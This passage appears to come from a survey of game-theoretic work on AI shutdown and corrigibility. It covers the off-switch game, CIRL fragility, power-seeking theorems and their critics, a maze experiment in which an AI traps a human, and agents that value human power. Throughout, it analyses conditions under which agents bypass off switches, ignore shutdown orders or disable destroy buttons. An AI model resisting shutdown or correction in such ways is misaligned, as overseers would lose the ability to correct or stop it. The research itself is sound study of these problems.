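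Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with legal penalties doesn't help either, because a system that already expects deletion has little more to lose. They also consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or retrained, while still letting humans put them to work. In their example, humans who exploit an obedient AI get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so the violence stops. But humans are safe only as long as they exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking.

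This solution is also fragile. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but humans can no longer give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for themselves. And since humans give something up by granting the right, an AI would expect them to repeal it when that became convenient. Humans have an especially strong incentive to break the arrangement if AI systems are becoming more powerful, because humans might prefer to fight while they can still win.

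Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts could then enforce small exchanges, such as computing power for a new medicine. Each exchange benefits both sides, and an attack would end all future exchanges. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it if either side broke it.

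In the table above, peace becomes an equilibrium once trade adds at least 2,000 to each side's peaceful payoff. Small exchanges are enough for patient players. A gain of 20 per period is worth 2,000 at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.9 the gain would have to be 200. If trade raises only the peaceful payoffs, however, attacking is still the best reply to an attack. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes an assurance game, in which the two sides still have to coordinate on the peaceful equilibrium.

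Larger gains from trade make peace more likely. If peace is worth 5,100 to each side, a player prefers it only when the chance of being attacked is below 9%. That threshold rises to 50% if peace is worth 6,000, and to 91% if it is worth 15,000.

The proposal therefore depends on humans having something worth trading for a long time. Salib and Goldstein think humans will, because even an AI that is better at everything could gain by leaving some work to humans and concentrating on what it does best. If both sides knew when trade would stop being worthwhile, each would want to attack just before the other did, which could move the attack earlier and earlier, back to the present.

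## When the agent is uncertain what the human wants

The agent in the button game knows exactly what each outcome is worth to it, but an agent that tries to do what a human wants rarely does. It may have to decide whether to delete a folder or restart a server without being sure that she would approve. If she reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the agent was about to do the wrong thing, so it can gain by letting her press it.

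### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this idea into the off-switch game, in which the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to allow its action or press the switch. The human knows the action's value to her, U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over U. Both players get U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, so the agent has no interests of its own.

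Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[U π(U)]. Without asking her, the agent would act if E[U] is positive and switch itself off if E[U] is negative, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is

Δ = E[U π(U)] − max(E[U], 0)

This Δ measures deference. Saklakov uses the same letter for the incentive to take control, so his agent resists when Δ is positive, while the agent here defers. The self-preservation incentive in the off-switch game is the value of acting at once minus the value of waiting, E[U] − E[U π(U)]. This equals −Δ when E[U] is zero or more. When E[U] is negative, a negative Δ only means that the agent would rather switch itself off than ask.

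Suppose U is 2 or −1 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 0.5. A human who never errs allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 1 and Δ is 0.5. If she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth

½ × 2(1 − ε) − ½ × ε = 1 − 1.5ε

This is more than 0.5 only if ε is below 1/3. If ε is above 1/3, the agent acts without asking, even though it wants exactly what she wants.

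People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the softmax rule can represent this. At β = 1, a softmax human allows the good action with probability 0.88 and the bad one with probability 0.27. Waiting is then worth 0.75, so Δ is about 0.25, and it stays positive as long as β is above about 0.42. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so a perfectly rational human has β = 0 in their notation.

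### Why uncertainty and reliability must both be present

When E[U] is positive and the human never errs, Δ is the expected harm she prevents, which is the probability that U is negative times the average loss in that case. In the example this is ½ × 1 = 0.5. When E[U] is negative, Δ comes from the good actions she allows that the agent would otherwise have given up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the agent never loses by deferring to a faultless human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks U could be positive or negative. They compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off.

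Suppose the agent is certain that U is 2. A faultless human would allow the action, so waiting and acting are both worth 2 and the agent is indifferent. But if there is a 1% chance that she presses the switch by mistake, waiting is worth 1.98 and the agent acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is certain of its task and the toddler doesn't understand it, so people wouldn't want the car to let the toddler switch it off.

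Uncertainty doesn't help either if the human's choice has nothing to do with U, because the agent then learns nothing from her answer.

For a softmax human and an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution, the trade-off has a simple form. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that such an agent defers exactly when

|μ| ≤ βσ²/2

where μ is the mean of its belief and σ² the variance (they too write β for the inverse). If either β or σ² is close to zero, the agent defers only when it has almost no opinion about whether the action is good. A normal belief with the same mean and variance as in the example, 0.5 and 2.25, requires a β of at least 0.44, which is close to the 0.42 found above.

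Making an agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies can lead it to wait for the human when acting would be better. Suppose the action's value, U, is 2 in 90% of cases and −1 in the rest, and the human errs 20% of the time. Acting is then worth 1.7 and waiting is worth 1.42. An agent designed to think the two values are equally likely would wait, and so lose 0.28 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this kind of loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from. They recommend representing the uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

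### Five numbers for any belief

Normal distributions and softmax humans are convenient but often unrealistic. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the agent's best choice depends on only five numbers, whatever it believes about U and about the human's mistakes:

- p, the probability that U is zero or more
- G, the average gain when it is
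- L, the average loss when U is negative
- r₊, the probability that the human decides correctly when U is zero or more
- r₋, the probability that she decides correctly when U is negative

Waiting is worth p r₊ G − (1 − p)(1 − r₋) L. (The printed theorem has r₋ where the proof correctly has 1 − r₋.) Subtracting the value of acting, pG − (1 − p)L, shows that the agent prefers waiting to acting when

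(1 − p) r₋ L > p (1 − r₊) G

The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit she blocks. The agent must also prefer waiting to switching itself off, so waiting must be worth more than 0.

These numbers can represent rare disasters, which a normal distribution models badly. Suppose an action gains 1 in 99% of cases and loses 50 in the remaining 1%. A supervisor who catches only half of the disasters prevents an average loss of 0.25 per action. The agent defers to her as long as she blocks less than about 25% of the good actions, but stops asking if she becomes so cautious that she blocks 30%.

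The agent also tolerates less human error when the possible gain is larger. In the earlier example, if the good action were worth 200 instead of 2, a faultless human would still add 0.5 by preventing the loss. But the agent would stop deferring once her error rate exceeded about 0.5%, because each mistaken press would lose a gain of 200.

To analyse the human as a rational player, Wängberg and colleagues assume that she sometimes wants the opposite of U and pursues that perfectly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call this assumption unrealistic and object that the agent never learns what she prefers. In their version, the human first reveals preferences between options, and the agent estimates her utility function from them. They prove that an agent facing a fallible human stays under her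 supervision only if it represents its uncertainty explicitly, rather than making only a single best estimate.

The two-outcome example shows why. An agent that replaces "2 or −1" with the average, 0.5, expects a softmax human with β = 1 to allow the action with probability 0.62. It values waiting at 0.31, less than the 0.5 it expects from acting, so it acts, even though the correct value of waiting is 0.75.

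Benavoli and colleagues also warn about how companies collect preference data. If people must choose between two answers that they cannot compare, they may choose differently on another day. The agent may then conclude that they are less rational than they are, which weakens its reason to defer to them.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant about the action. In the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, the assistant also had private information, and the best joint plan bypassed a perfectly rational human half the time. In a variant with three versions of the operating system and two types of code, the assistant bypasses her because she is better informed. All six combinations are equally likely, and both players receive the same payoff if the code runs:

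| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Only the assistant sees the type of code. If the human sees just the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to always ask and for the human to agree only if the version is 2.0. This plan is worth (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she sees the full version number, always asking gives an average of 7/6, because she can also agree on version 1.1. The players do better still if the assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. She then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees otherwise, for an average of (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. The assistant therefore benefits her by avoiding her off switch half the time.

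If the assistant could tell her the type of code, she could block both harmful combinations, and always asking would be worth 5/3. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, or the human already knows it. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask. However, adding limited communication can make the assistant ask less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one additional message changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

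An assistant that asks only about code B reveals the type of code by asking. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the question implies, to separate this effect from the others. The result in their variant is the same with such a human, because her decision for each version doesn't change. In other games, giving her more information lowers the payoff she and the assistant can achieve, so the assistant could have a reason to keep her less informed.

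### Several agents

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extended the off-switch game to more than one agent, although Agrawal and colleagues point out that its results cover only two special cases. Their own paper asks whether agents that would each defer when alone still defer as a group. They illustrate the problem with two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each system can act, wait for its own government, or switch off:

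| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the other system is off, each system prefers to wait, which gives 5 rather than 4. When both are running, there are two equilibria in which neither randomises. In one, both wait, and in the other, both act. As in the button game, mistrust can sustain the worse one. With these payoffs that takes a lot of mistrust, because a system prefers to wait unless it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act.

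In the general model, the agents share one payoff and want to serve the same human. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that defer alone also defer together, whatever their beliefs. Small departures from this sum can change the result. Suppose an agent believes its action is worth 0.4 on average, with a variance of 1, and the human has β = 1. The agent defers because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15 and the agent expects the other to act, its own contribution is worth 0.55 on average, so it acts without asking. Its preference for acting is slight because 0.55 is close to the threshold, but a larger bonus would strengthen it. Agrawal and colleagues leave open how the problem changes with more agents and with beliefs that develop over repeated play.

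### Repeated play and learning

In a game with only one round, an agent loses no future opportunities by switching off. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) describes a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games in which an agent learns a human's goals while helping her.) The agent proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. The agent now knows that this action is bad, but the other might be good, and 99 rounds remain. So instead of shutting down, it skips the round and proposes the other action in the next.

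The agent ignores the human's order to shut down because that order is her only way to reject a proposal. Freedman and Gleave restore deference by also letting her say "wait". If she still chooses shutdown, the agent can infer that it has nothing better to offer and has no reason to stay on.

The agent can also learn enough from the human's first answer that asking again is no longer worthwhile. Suppose it faces the same action, worth either 2 or −1, in two successive rounds. A press stops the agent only for that round, and the agent never observes what the action was worth. The human errs 20% of the time. In the first round, asking is worth 0.7 and acting without asking is worth 0.5, so the agent asks. If she approves, the agent becomes 80% confident that the action is worth 2. In the second round, it then acts without asking, because that is worth 1.4 and asking is worth only 1.24. If she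 refuses, it asks again, because asking is worth 0.16 and acting without asking is worth −0.4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might disable its switch, learn about U from a source other than the human, and only then decide what to do. In the example, learning U for certain this way is worth 1, compared with 0.7 for asking a human who errs 20% of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of such alternatives as a third condition for deference, along with uncertainty and a reliable human. It also cites a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent can serve an imperfectly rational human better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her orders.

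Asking also takes time and attention. Even if the human never makes mistakes, the agent in the two-outcome example stops asking if each question lowers its payoff by more than 0.5. Freedman and Gleave point out that this problem is hard to avoid in long tasks. People make more mistakes when they judge long plans, so the agent should ask about small steps, but then it has to ask far more often. For example, a household robot that checked before picking up every mug would be nearly useless.

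If the agent's beliefs are accurate, none of this harms the human on average. The agent stops asking when her answers no longer improve the expected result enough to make asking worthwhile. Yudkowsky and others have nevertheless raised the problem of "fully updated deference", in which an agent that has learned everything it can about human preferences has no further reason to accept correction. Gleave replies that this may be acceptable if the agent has learned them perfectly. The danger is that an agent that has learned them wrongly may be just as sure it is right.

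### The objection from a wrong prior

Carey makes this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In his game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The human knows the risky action's value. The AI system usually has the correct reward function, but 10% of the time a programming error reverses a sign in it, turning the −50 into 54. The faulty system then prefers the risky action either way. Nothing the human says can give it a reason to stop, so it ignores an order to shut down.

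In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and the action really is worth −50. This lowers the average by 2.5, while the other cases together can add at most 1.9, so the human would be better off without the system. If its programmers instead make it always obey shutdown orders, she can ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it chooses the risky one. She then gets 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

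Carey says that, with trivial changes to the game, a wrong prior (the agent's belief before it receives any evidence) would cause the same trouble. Suppose U is still 2 or −1 with equal probability, but the agent is 95% sure that it is 2. It would defer to a faultless human because it still thinks she might prevent a loss, but the highest error rate at which it defers falls from 33% to 2.6%. If she errs 10% of the time, the agent values acting at 1.85 and waiting at about 1.71, so it acts. Under the true probabilities, acting is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.85.

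One refusal would lower the agent's confidence to 68%, which is low enough that it would defer. But the agent doesn't ask, so it never hears the refusal. A completely certain agent would not change its mind even after a refusal, because it would attribute every refusal to human error.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects to the earlier assumption that the agent is already trying to maximise the human's utility. If the agent instead gets a payoff of 0.5 from acting, whatever U is, the human's knowledge of U doesn't help it. Waiting can only reduce its payoff, so it bypasses her.

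### Replies to the objection

Gleave grants that wrong beliefs are a real problem but says that any method can fail if someone implements it badly. He also doubts that people want a strictly obedient assistant, and would prefer one that asks only when it is unsure. Such an assistant must be well calibrated, meaning that it is right about as often as it expects to be. Gleave thinks designers also need some protection against wrong models, and says that no good theory yet combines this protection with calibrated uncertainty.

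Freedman and Gleave add that the agents in their examples fail fairly safely, because they tend to pause or look for more information and are unlikely to take an action the human has just rejected. This is somewhat reassuring about agents with accurate models, but Carey's faulty system does what the human told it not to do.

*Human Control* gives conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. Two of these conditions are that the agent knows everything the human observes and that the human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better. The first fails in the file-deletion game, where the assistant cannot see the human's software version, and the second fails when the supervisor is fallible.

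Other researchers no longer rely on uncertainty to make the agent defer. Benavoli and colleagues give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the agent's task, so no gain on the task can justify disobeying them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, similarly ranks deference first, followed by keeping the switch accessible, honesty, limited side effects and finally the task. He proves that this agent defers in a single-round version of Garber and colleagues' game and claims guarantees for longer games.

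An agent that always defers has to accept the human's mistakes. If she errs 40% of the time and the agent's prior is correct, always deferring reduces the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.4. With the overconfident prior and a 10% error rate, it raises the payoff from 0.5 to 0.85. The absolute ranking therefore protects against a wrong prior over U, but not against a wrong belief about which of the agent's actions would stop the switch from working.

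## When the agent's reward function is unknown

In the off-switch game, the agent doesn't know what the human wants, but the analyst knows the agent's reward function. For an AI system that nobody has built yet, the analyst may not know the reward function. The analyst can then consider many possible reward functions and ask how many of them would make it best for the agent to avoid shutdown.

### Counting reward functions

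Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of ten states, of which one is off and nine are jobs. The analyst draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution. If γ is near 1, the reward the agent collects on the way hardly matters, so it does best by going to the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal for a tenth of reward functions. With k jobs, the share is 1/(k + 1), which is a half when k is 1 and 1% when k is 99.

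The agent in the button game has only one job, so this count gives no reason to expect it to resist shutdown. It resists because the modeller set a higher reward for running than for being off. In the count, the off state's reward, z, is random like the others. If the analyst instead fixed z at 0 and drew the other rewards from between 0 and 1, shutdown would never be optimal, so the zero-point problem affects the count too.

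The share also depends on the agent's patience. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent must spend one period in a corridor, with reward h, before it starts a job. If M is the reward of its best job, shutdown is better when z is above (1 − γ)h + γM. This happens for a share

1 − (1 − γ)/2 − γk/(k + 1)

of reward functions. With nine jobs, that is 10% as γ approaches 1, 14% at γ = 0.9 and 30% at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 it is 50%, because the agent then compares only the off state and the corridor.

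### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed this kind of counting into a general theory. They measure how much an agent can achieve from a state by a quantity they write in capitals:

POWER_D(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and V*_R(s) is the highest value that an agent with reward function R can reach from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the discounted total into a reward per period. POWER is therefore the average reward per period that an agent could get after starting at s if it perfectly pursued a goal drawn at random from D.

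If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can move into any of k jobs and stay there has a POWER of k/(k + 1), the average of the highest of k draws. This is 0.9 for nine jobs but only 1/2 for one job, the same as for the off state, so POWER depends on the agent's options, and running does not by itself increase it.

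POWER depends on the distribution D over reward functions. If D assigns all probability to a reward function that rewards only being off, the off state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues also warn that the action leading to more POWER can be suboptimal under most reward functions. This is because POWER averages values, while counting reward functions only records which action is best under each. For example, if one action is worth 1 under nine of ten equally likely reward functions and 0 under the tenth, and another is worth 0 under those nine and 100 under the tenth, the second has the higher average value but the first is best under nine of the ten.

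### The theorem and its symmetry condition

The theorem about optimal actions doesn't require independent rewards. It compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s. Each policy produces a visit distribution, which lists the discounted number of periods the agent spends in each state. The theorem has two conditions:

- The visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after a′. This means that by swapping the names of some pairs of states, one can turn everything the agent could do after a′ into something it could do after a.
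- From s, the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of these actions or an equivalent one.

A relabelling of a reward function redistributes the same rewards among the states. Under the two conditions, at least as many relabellings favour a as favour a′. This holds for every γ and for any starting reward function or distribution over reward functions.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to off, job A and job B in six ways. Whenever off has the 3, swapping its reward with job A's gives an assignment in which job A is best. Two different assignments never become the same one after the swap, so off can't be best more often than job A. Off is best in two of the six assignments, and a job is best in the other four.

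Exact copies are rare in realistic environments. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a second result for agents that maximise their average reward per period, the case γ = 1. Only the agent's possible long-run behaviour then has to match, because what it does before settling into that behaviour doesn't affect the average. Optimal policies therefore tend not to end in any given state if the agent could instead stay in at least two others. The off state has no exit, so optimal policies tend to avoid entering it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's score. Turner and colleagues leave open how far this result about optimal actions extends to γ slightly below 1.

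A relabelling also moves any loss that comes with resisting shutdown, as if it were just another reward. If resistance always has the same cost, the symmetry fails. Suppose the agent in the button game can choose among several jobs, with uniform rewards between 0 and 1 for each job and for being off. With a press probability of 0.1, it disables the button for the following shares of reward functions:

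| | One job | Nine jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No cost, γ = 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| Cost of 2, γ = 0.9 | 17% | 48% |
| Cost of 2, γ = 0.99 | 48% | 88% |

With nine jobs, most reward functions make running better than being off. But at γ = 0.9, slightly fewer than half make it worth giving up 2 units of reward to keep running. A more patient agent, with a higher γ, has more future reward to lose by being off, so that loss of 2 matters less.

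### What "most" counts

"Most reward functions" here means most relabellings, with each counted once, so it doesn't predict what share of trained systems would avoid shutdown. If every developer deliberately gave the off state the highest reward, shutdown would be optimal for every agent they built, but with ten states it would still be optimal under only 10% of relabellings. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

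The philosopher David Thorstad makes this his main objection to the counting method. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he describes an agent that can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. It values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, so it shuts down. Swapping the 3 with the value of a state in one of the rooms would make it enter that room, but the agent acts on the values it actually has. The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values.

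Thorstad doubts that an agent that can learn values from reasonable training is likely to take an action just because most ways of reassigning its rewards among outcomes favour that action. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have had such values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the share of reassignments that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit a crime.

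The result also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. With 90 dream states and nine jobs, Dreamland is best for 91% of reward functions. If this percentage predicted behaviour, designers could stop agents from resisting just by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would value all the dream states about equally, they should count as one state, and we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states in a model.

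A defender can reply that the nine jobs differ in ways that might matter for the agent's goals, while the dream states don't. This is reasonable, but an analyst then needs some idea of the agent's goals before counting. If the agent is also indifferent between the nine jobs, they count as one too, and the share for shutdown rises from 10% to 50%. Softmax had a similar weakness, since listing more ways to disable the button made the agent more likely to disable it.

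### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say it isn't yet clear when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that something, such as money or staying switched on, would help with many goals. The second is that agents with many different goals will pursue it. The third is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

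The argument that AI will probably take over depends on the third claim. On Thorstad's reading, a result about avoiding shutdown is mainly relevant to whether people could switch off an AI that was already trying to take over, and it doesn't show that the AI would try.

Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and so will take them from people. But valuing options doesn't imply causing a catastrophe to preserve them. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce the agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. The second is that an agent seeking POWER is by definition seeking power. But POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent may want that ability for a purpose such as saving whales.

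These points weaken the argument for expecting takeover more than the argument for expecting resistance to shutdown. The theorem covers any reward function, including those of agents with no hostile aims toward humanity, and an agent could disable its off switch without harming anyone else. An analyst who only wants to know whether avoiding shutdown is optimal doesn't need the third claim. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that even the conclusion that AI systems will be catastrophically difficult to shut down needs much stronger premises than the usefulness of self-preservation.

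The 2024 paper also objects that such theorems use a model too simple to describe human thought for agents clever enough to overpower humanity, and that they leave out moral understanding. The first objection seems weak, because a Markov decision process describes the agent's choices and their consequences, and finding the optimal policy may take any amount of intelligence. The second is more serious, because moral concern would have to appear in the reward function, and random relabellings would then reward harming people as readily as helping them.

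### How defenders reply

In response to the point about designers, Turner and colleagues say that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but their theorem doesn't show how hard it is.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the counting method as a way to represent ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to think one relabelling is more likely than another, so the count describes a default tendency. Two further premises connect this tendency to what developers should expect. The first is that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goals, and the second is that developers can't be very confident, before they first deploy a system, that training has removed the tendency. This answers Thorstad's objection only if the second premise is true, and Tarsney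 himself says it is unclear how hard alignment will be.

He also removes some restrictions of the earlier theorems. His agents can have any utilities over final outcomes, so they don't need to maximise a discounted sum of rewards. He concludes that power helps with most goals, but that we often can't say which of two options gives more power without knowing the goals.

Which option is better on average can depend on the distribution over utilities, even if that distribution is symmetric across outcomes. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent choose between two of them. Option B lets it choose any of the ten with probability 0.7, and otherwise gives it one fixed outcome. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, A is worth 0.67 on average and B is worth 0.79. If instead one outcome, chosen at random, is worth 0 and the other nine are worth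 1, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.97 on average.

The difficulty disappears if one option gives the agent absolute power, because being able to choose any outcome is at least as good as every other option, whatever the agent's goals. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to favour the same means, predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The prediction is less clear for an agent that can only disable an off switch.

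Another reply concerns the assumption that agents behave optimally. According to *The Veto Variable*, Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers that can be aimed at different goals by changing a parameter. *The Veto Variable* also cites Turner's warning that trained policies may not optimise reward, so even this extension doesn't establish what trained systems will do.

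### A human and an AI in a maze

The theorem has only one agent, so it can't show whether one player's gain in POWER is another's loss. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) extends POWER to two players, a human (Agent H) and a powerful AI (Agent A). In its main experiment, the players move around a maze with 31 cells. A state records both positions, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 states when the players may share a cell. Each player's reward for every state is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the other player's, so their goals are unrelated.

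The experiment has three steps:

1. For each of Agent H's reward functions, compute its best policy while Agent A moves at random.
2. Freeze that policy, and compute Agent A's best policy against it for a reward function drawn for Agent A.
3. Let both players follow these policies, and average each player's value over many pairs of reward functions. After the same adjustments as in the one-player formula, this gives each player's POWER in each state.

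Harris and simonsdsuo then measured the correlation between the two players' POWER across states. They repeated the experiment with a rule that the players can't occupy the same cell:

| | Players may share a cell | Players may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so states that are good for one player tend to be bad for the other, even though their goals are unrelated. The players affect each other even when they can share a cell, because each player's reward depends on both positions.

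A correlation doesn't show how much either player loses. At γ = 0.1, when the players can share a cell, moving Agent A from a corridor to a junction gives it more options and lowers Agent H's POWER by only 4%, from 0.680 to 0.653.

The rule against sharing a cell has opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted players. At γ = 0.1, both players have less POWER when they are adjacent, because they get in each other's way. This gives them a common interest in keeping apart, so the correlation becomes less negative. At γ = 0.99, Agent A can benefit from trapping Agent H in a dead-end corridor. Agent A's POWER is highest in states where it is close enough to do this, and Agent H's POWER is low in those states. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this effect appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9.

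Related goals reduce the conflict. On a smaller grid of nine cells, independent rewards gave a POWER correlation of about −0.5. Identical rewards gave a correlation of 1 because both players always receive the same amount. When the players shared a reward function with some probability and otherwise had independent ones, the POWER correlation reached zero at a reward correlation of about 0.2. This number depends on how the two cases are mixed, so it doesn't measure how closely a real AI's goals would have to match ours.

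In the corridor, one agent gains by restricting another, a concrete example of what Turner and colleagues conjecture. But the experiments use only a few small grids, and Agent A cannot harm Agent H or take its resources. They show that unrelated goals can produce conflict, but not how often this happens or whether the conflict would extend to disempowering humanity.

### What the frozen human contributes

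Agent H represents a human with a different fixed policy for each of its reward functions. These policies stay the same when Agent A stops moving at random and instead chooses its best reply to the exact policy Agent H is following. Agent H's POWER therefore measures how well its existing policies work in a world that an AI has changed, rather than the best it could do there.

Learning second gives Agent A an advantage even in a symmetric game. Suppose Agent H chooses one of two rows and Agent A one of two columns, with independent uniform rewards for each player in all four cells. Agent H chooses its row as if Agent A would pick a column at random, and Agent A then picks the column in that row that gives it the higher reward. On average, Agent A gets 0.667 and Agent H gets 0.617. If Agent H learned second, these figures would be reversed.

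In the maze, a human who knew about the AI might avoid the dead-end corridor, or leave before the AI could block it. Her POWER in the states near the corridor would then be higher, and the correlation might be less negative. But a human who adapts could also start blocking the AI and worsen the conflict. None of the reported correlations involves a human who adapts, so the experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

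Freezing the human's policy means the analyst doesn't have to choose an equilibrium before measuring POWER. If both players responded to each other, there could be several equilibria, as in the button game, and a state could have a different POWER in each. But the analyst still has to choose how Agent A behaves while Agent H is learning, because the frozen policy depends on it. In early tests, Agent H was easier to exploit if it had learned alongside an Agent A that followed a fixed routine than alongside one that moved at random.

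## A full analysis: pause and destroy buttons for an agent that values human power

POWER measures what an agent could achieve if its goal were drawn at random. Heitzig and Potham base an agent's objective on a similar measure for people, so its reward rises when humans can reach more of the goals they might have. The agent doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants, and it isn't rewarded for staying switched on. Even so, Heitzig and Potham conclude in their 2025 paper that the agent would usually disable a button that destroys it, and sometimes one that only pauses it. Their 2026 paper rebuilds the theory from axioms and includes a proof about the same two buttons.

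### From her goals to the agent's reward

An example adapted from the 2025 supplement shows how the equations fit together. A human wants either task A or task B, and the agent can do either. She has two buttons. The agent can label them, which commits it to doing A if she presses one and B if she presses the other. It can leave them unlabelled and react to a press in a way she doesn't know. Or it can do A without waiting for her.

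**Her cautious Q-values.** For each goal g and each of her actions a_h,

Q_h(s, g, a_h) = min over a_r of E[ U_h(s′, g) + γ_h V_h(s′, g) ]

U_h is 1 when she reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, she expects the worst action the agent has not ruled out. If the buttons have labels, the right button is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, ignoring discounting. If they don't, the agent might still do the wrong task after either press, so both are worth 0. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this pessimism because it gives the agent a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic.

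The human applies the softmax rule to these values. At β_h = 3, she presses the correct button with probability 0.95 when the buttons are labelled, but she can only guess when they are not.

The agent then calculates how likely she is to reach each goal, V^e(s, g). It uses her policy from the previous step, but replaces the worst-case assumption about its own behaviour with what it will actually do. Her probability of reaching either goal is 0.95 with labelled buttons and 0.5 with unlabelled ones. If the agent just does A, her probability is 1 for A and 0 for B.

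**Her power.** The agent adds these up over all her possible goals:

X(s) = Σ_g V^e(s, g)^ζ

X is an effective number of goals the human can reach, and her power in bits is log₂ X. With ζ = 2, two goals that she can reach for certain count as 2, but two that she reaches half the time count as only 0.5, so the agent prefers to give her reliable options. X is 1.81 with labelled buttons, 1 if the agent just does A, and 0.5 with unlabelled buttons.

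**The agent's reward.** Adding over all humans h,

U_r(s) = −( Σ_h X_h(s)^(−ξ) )^η

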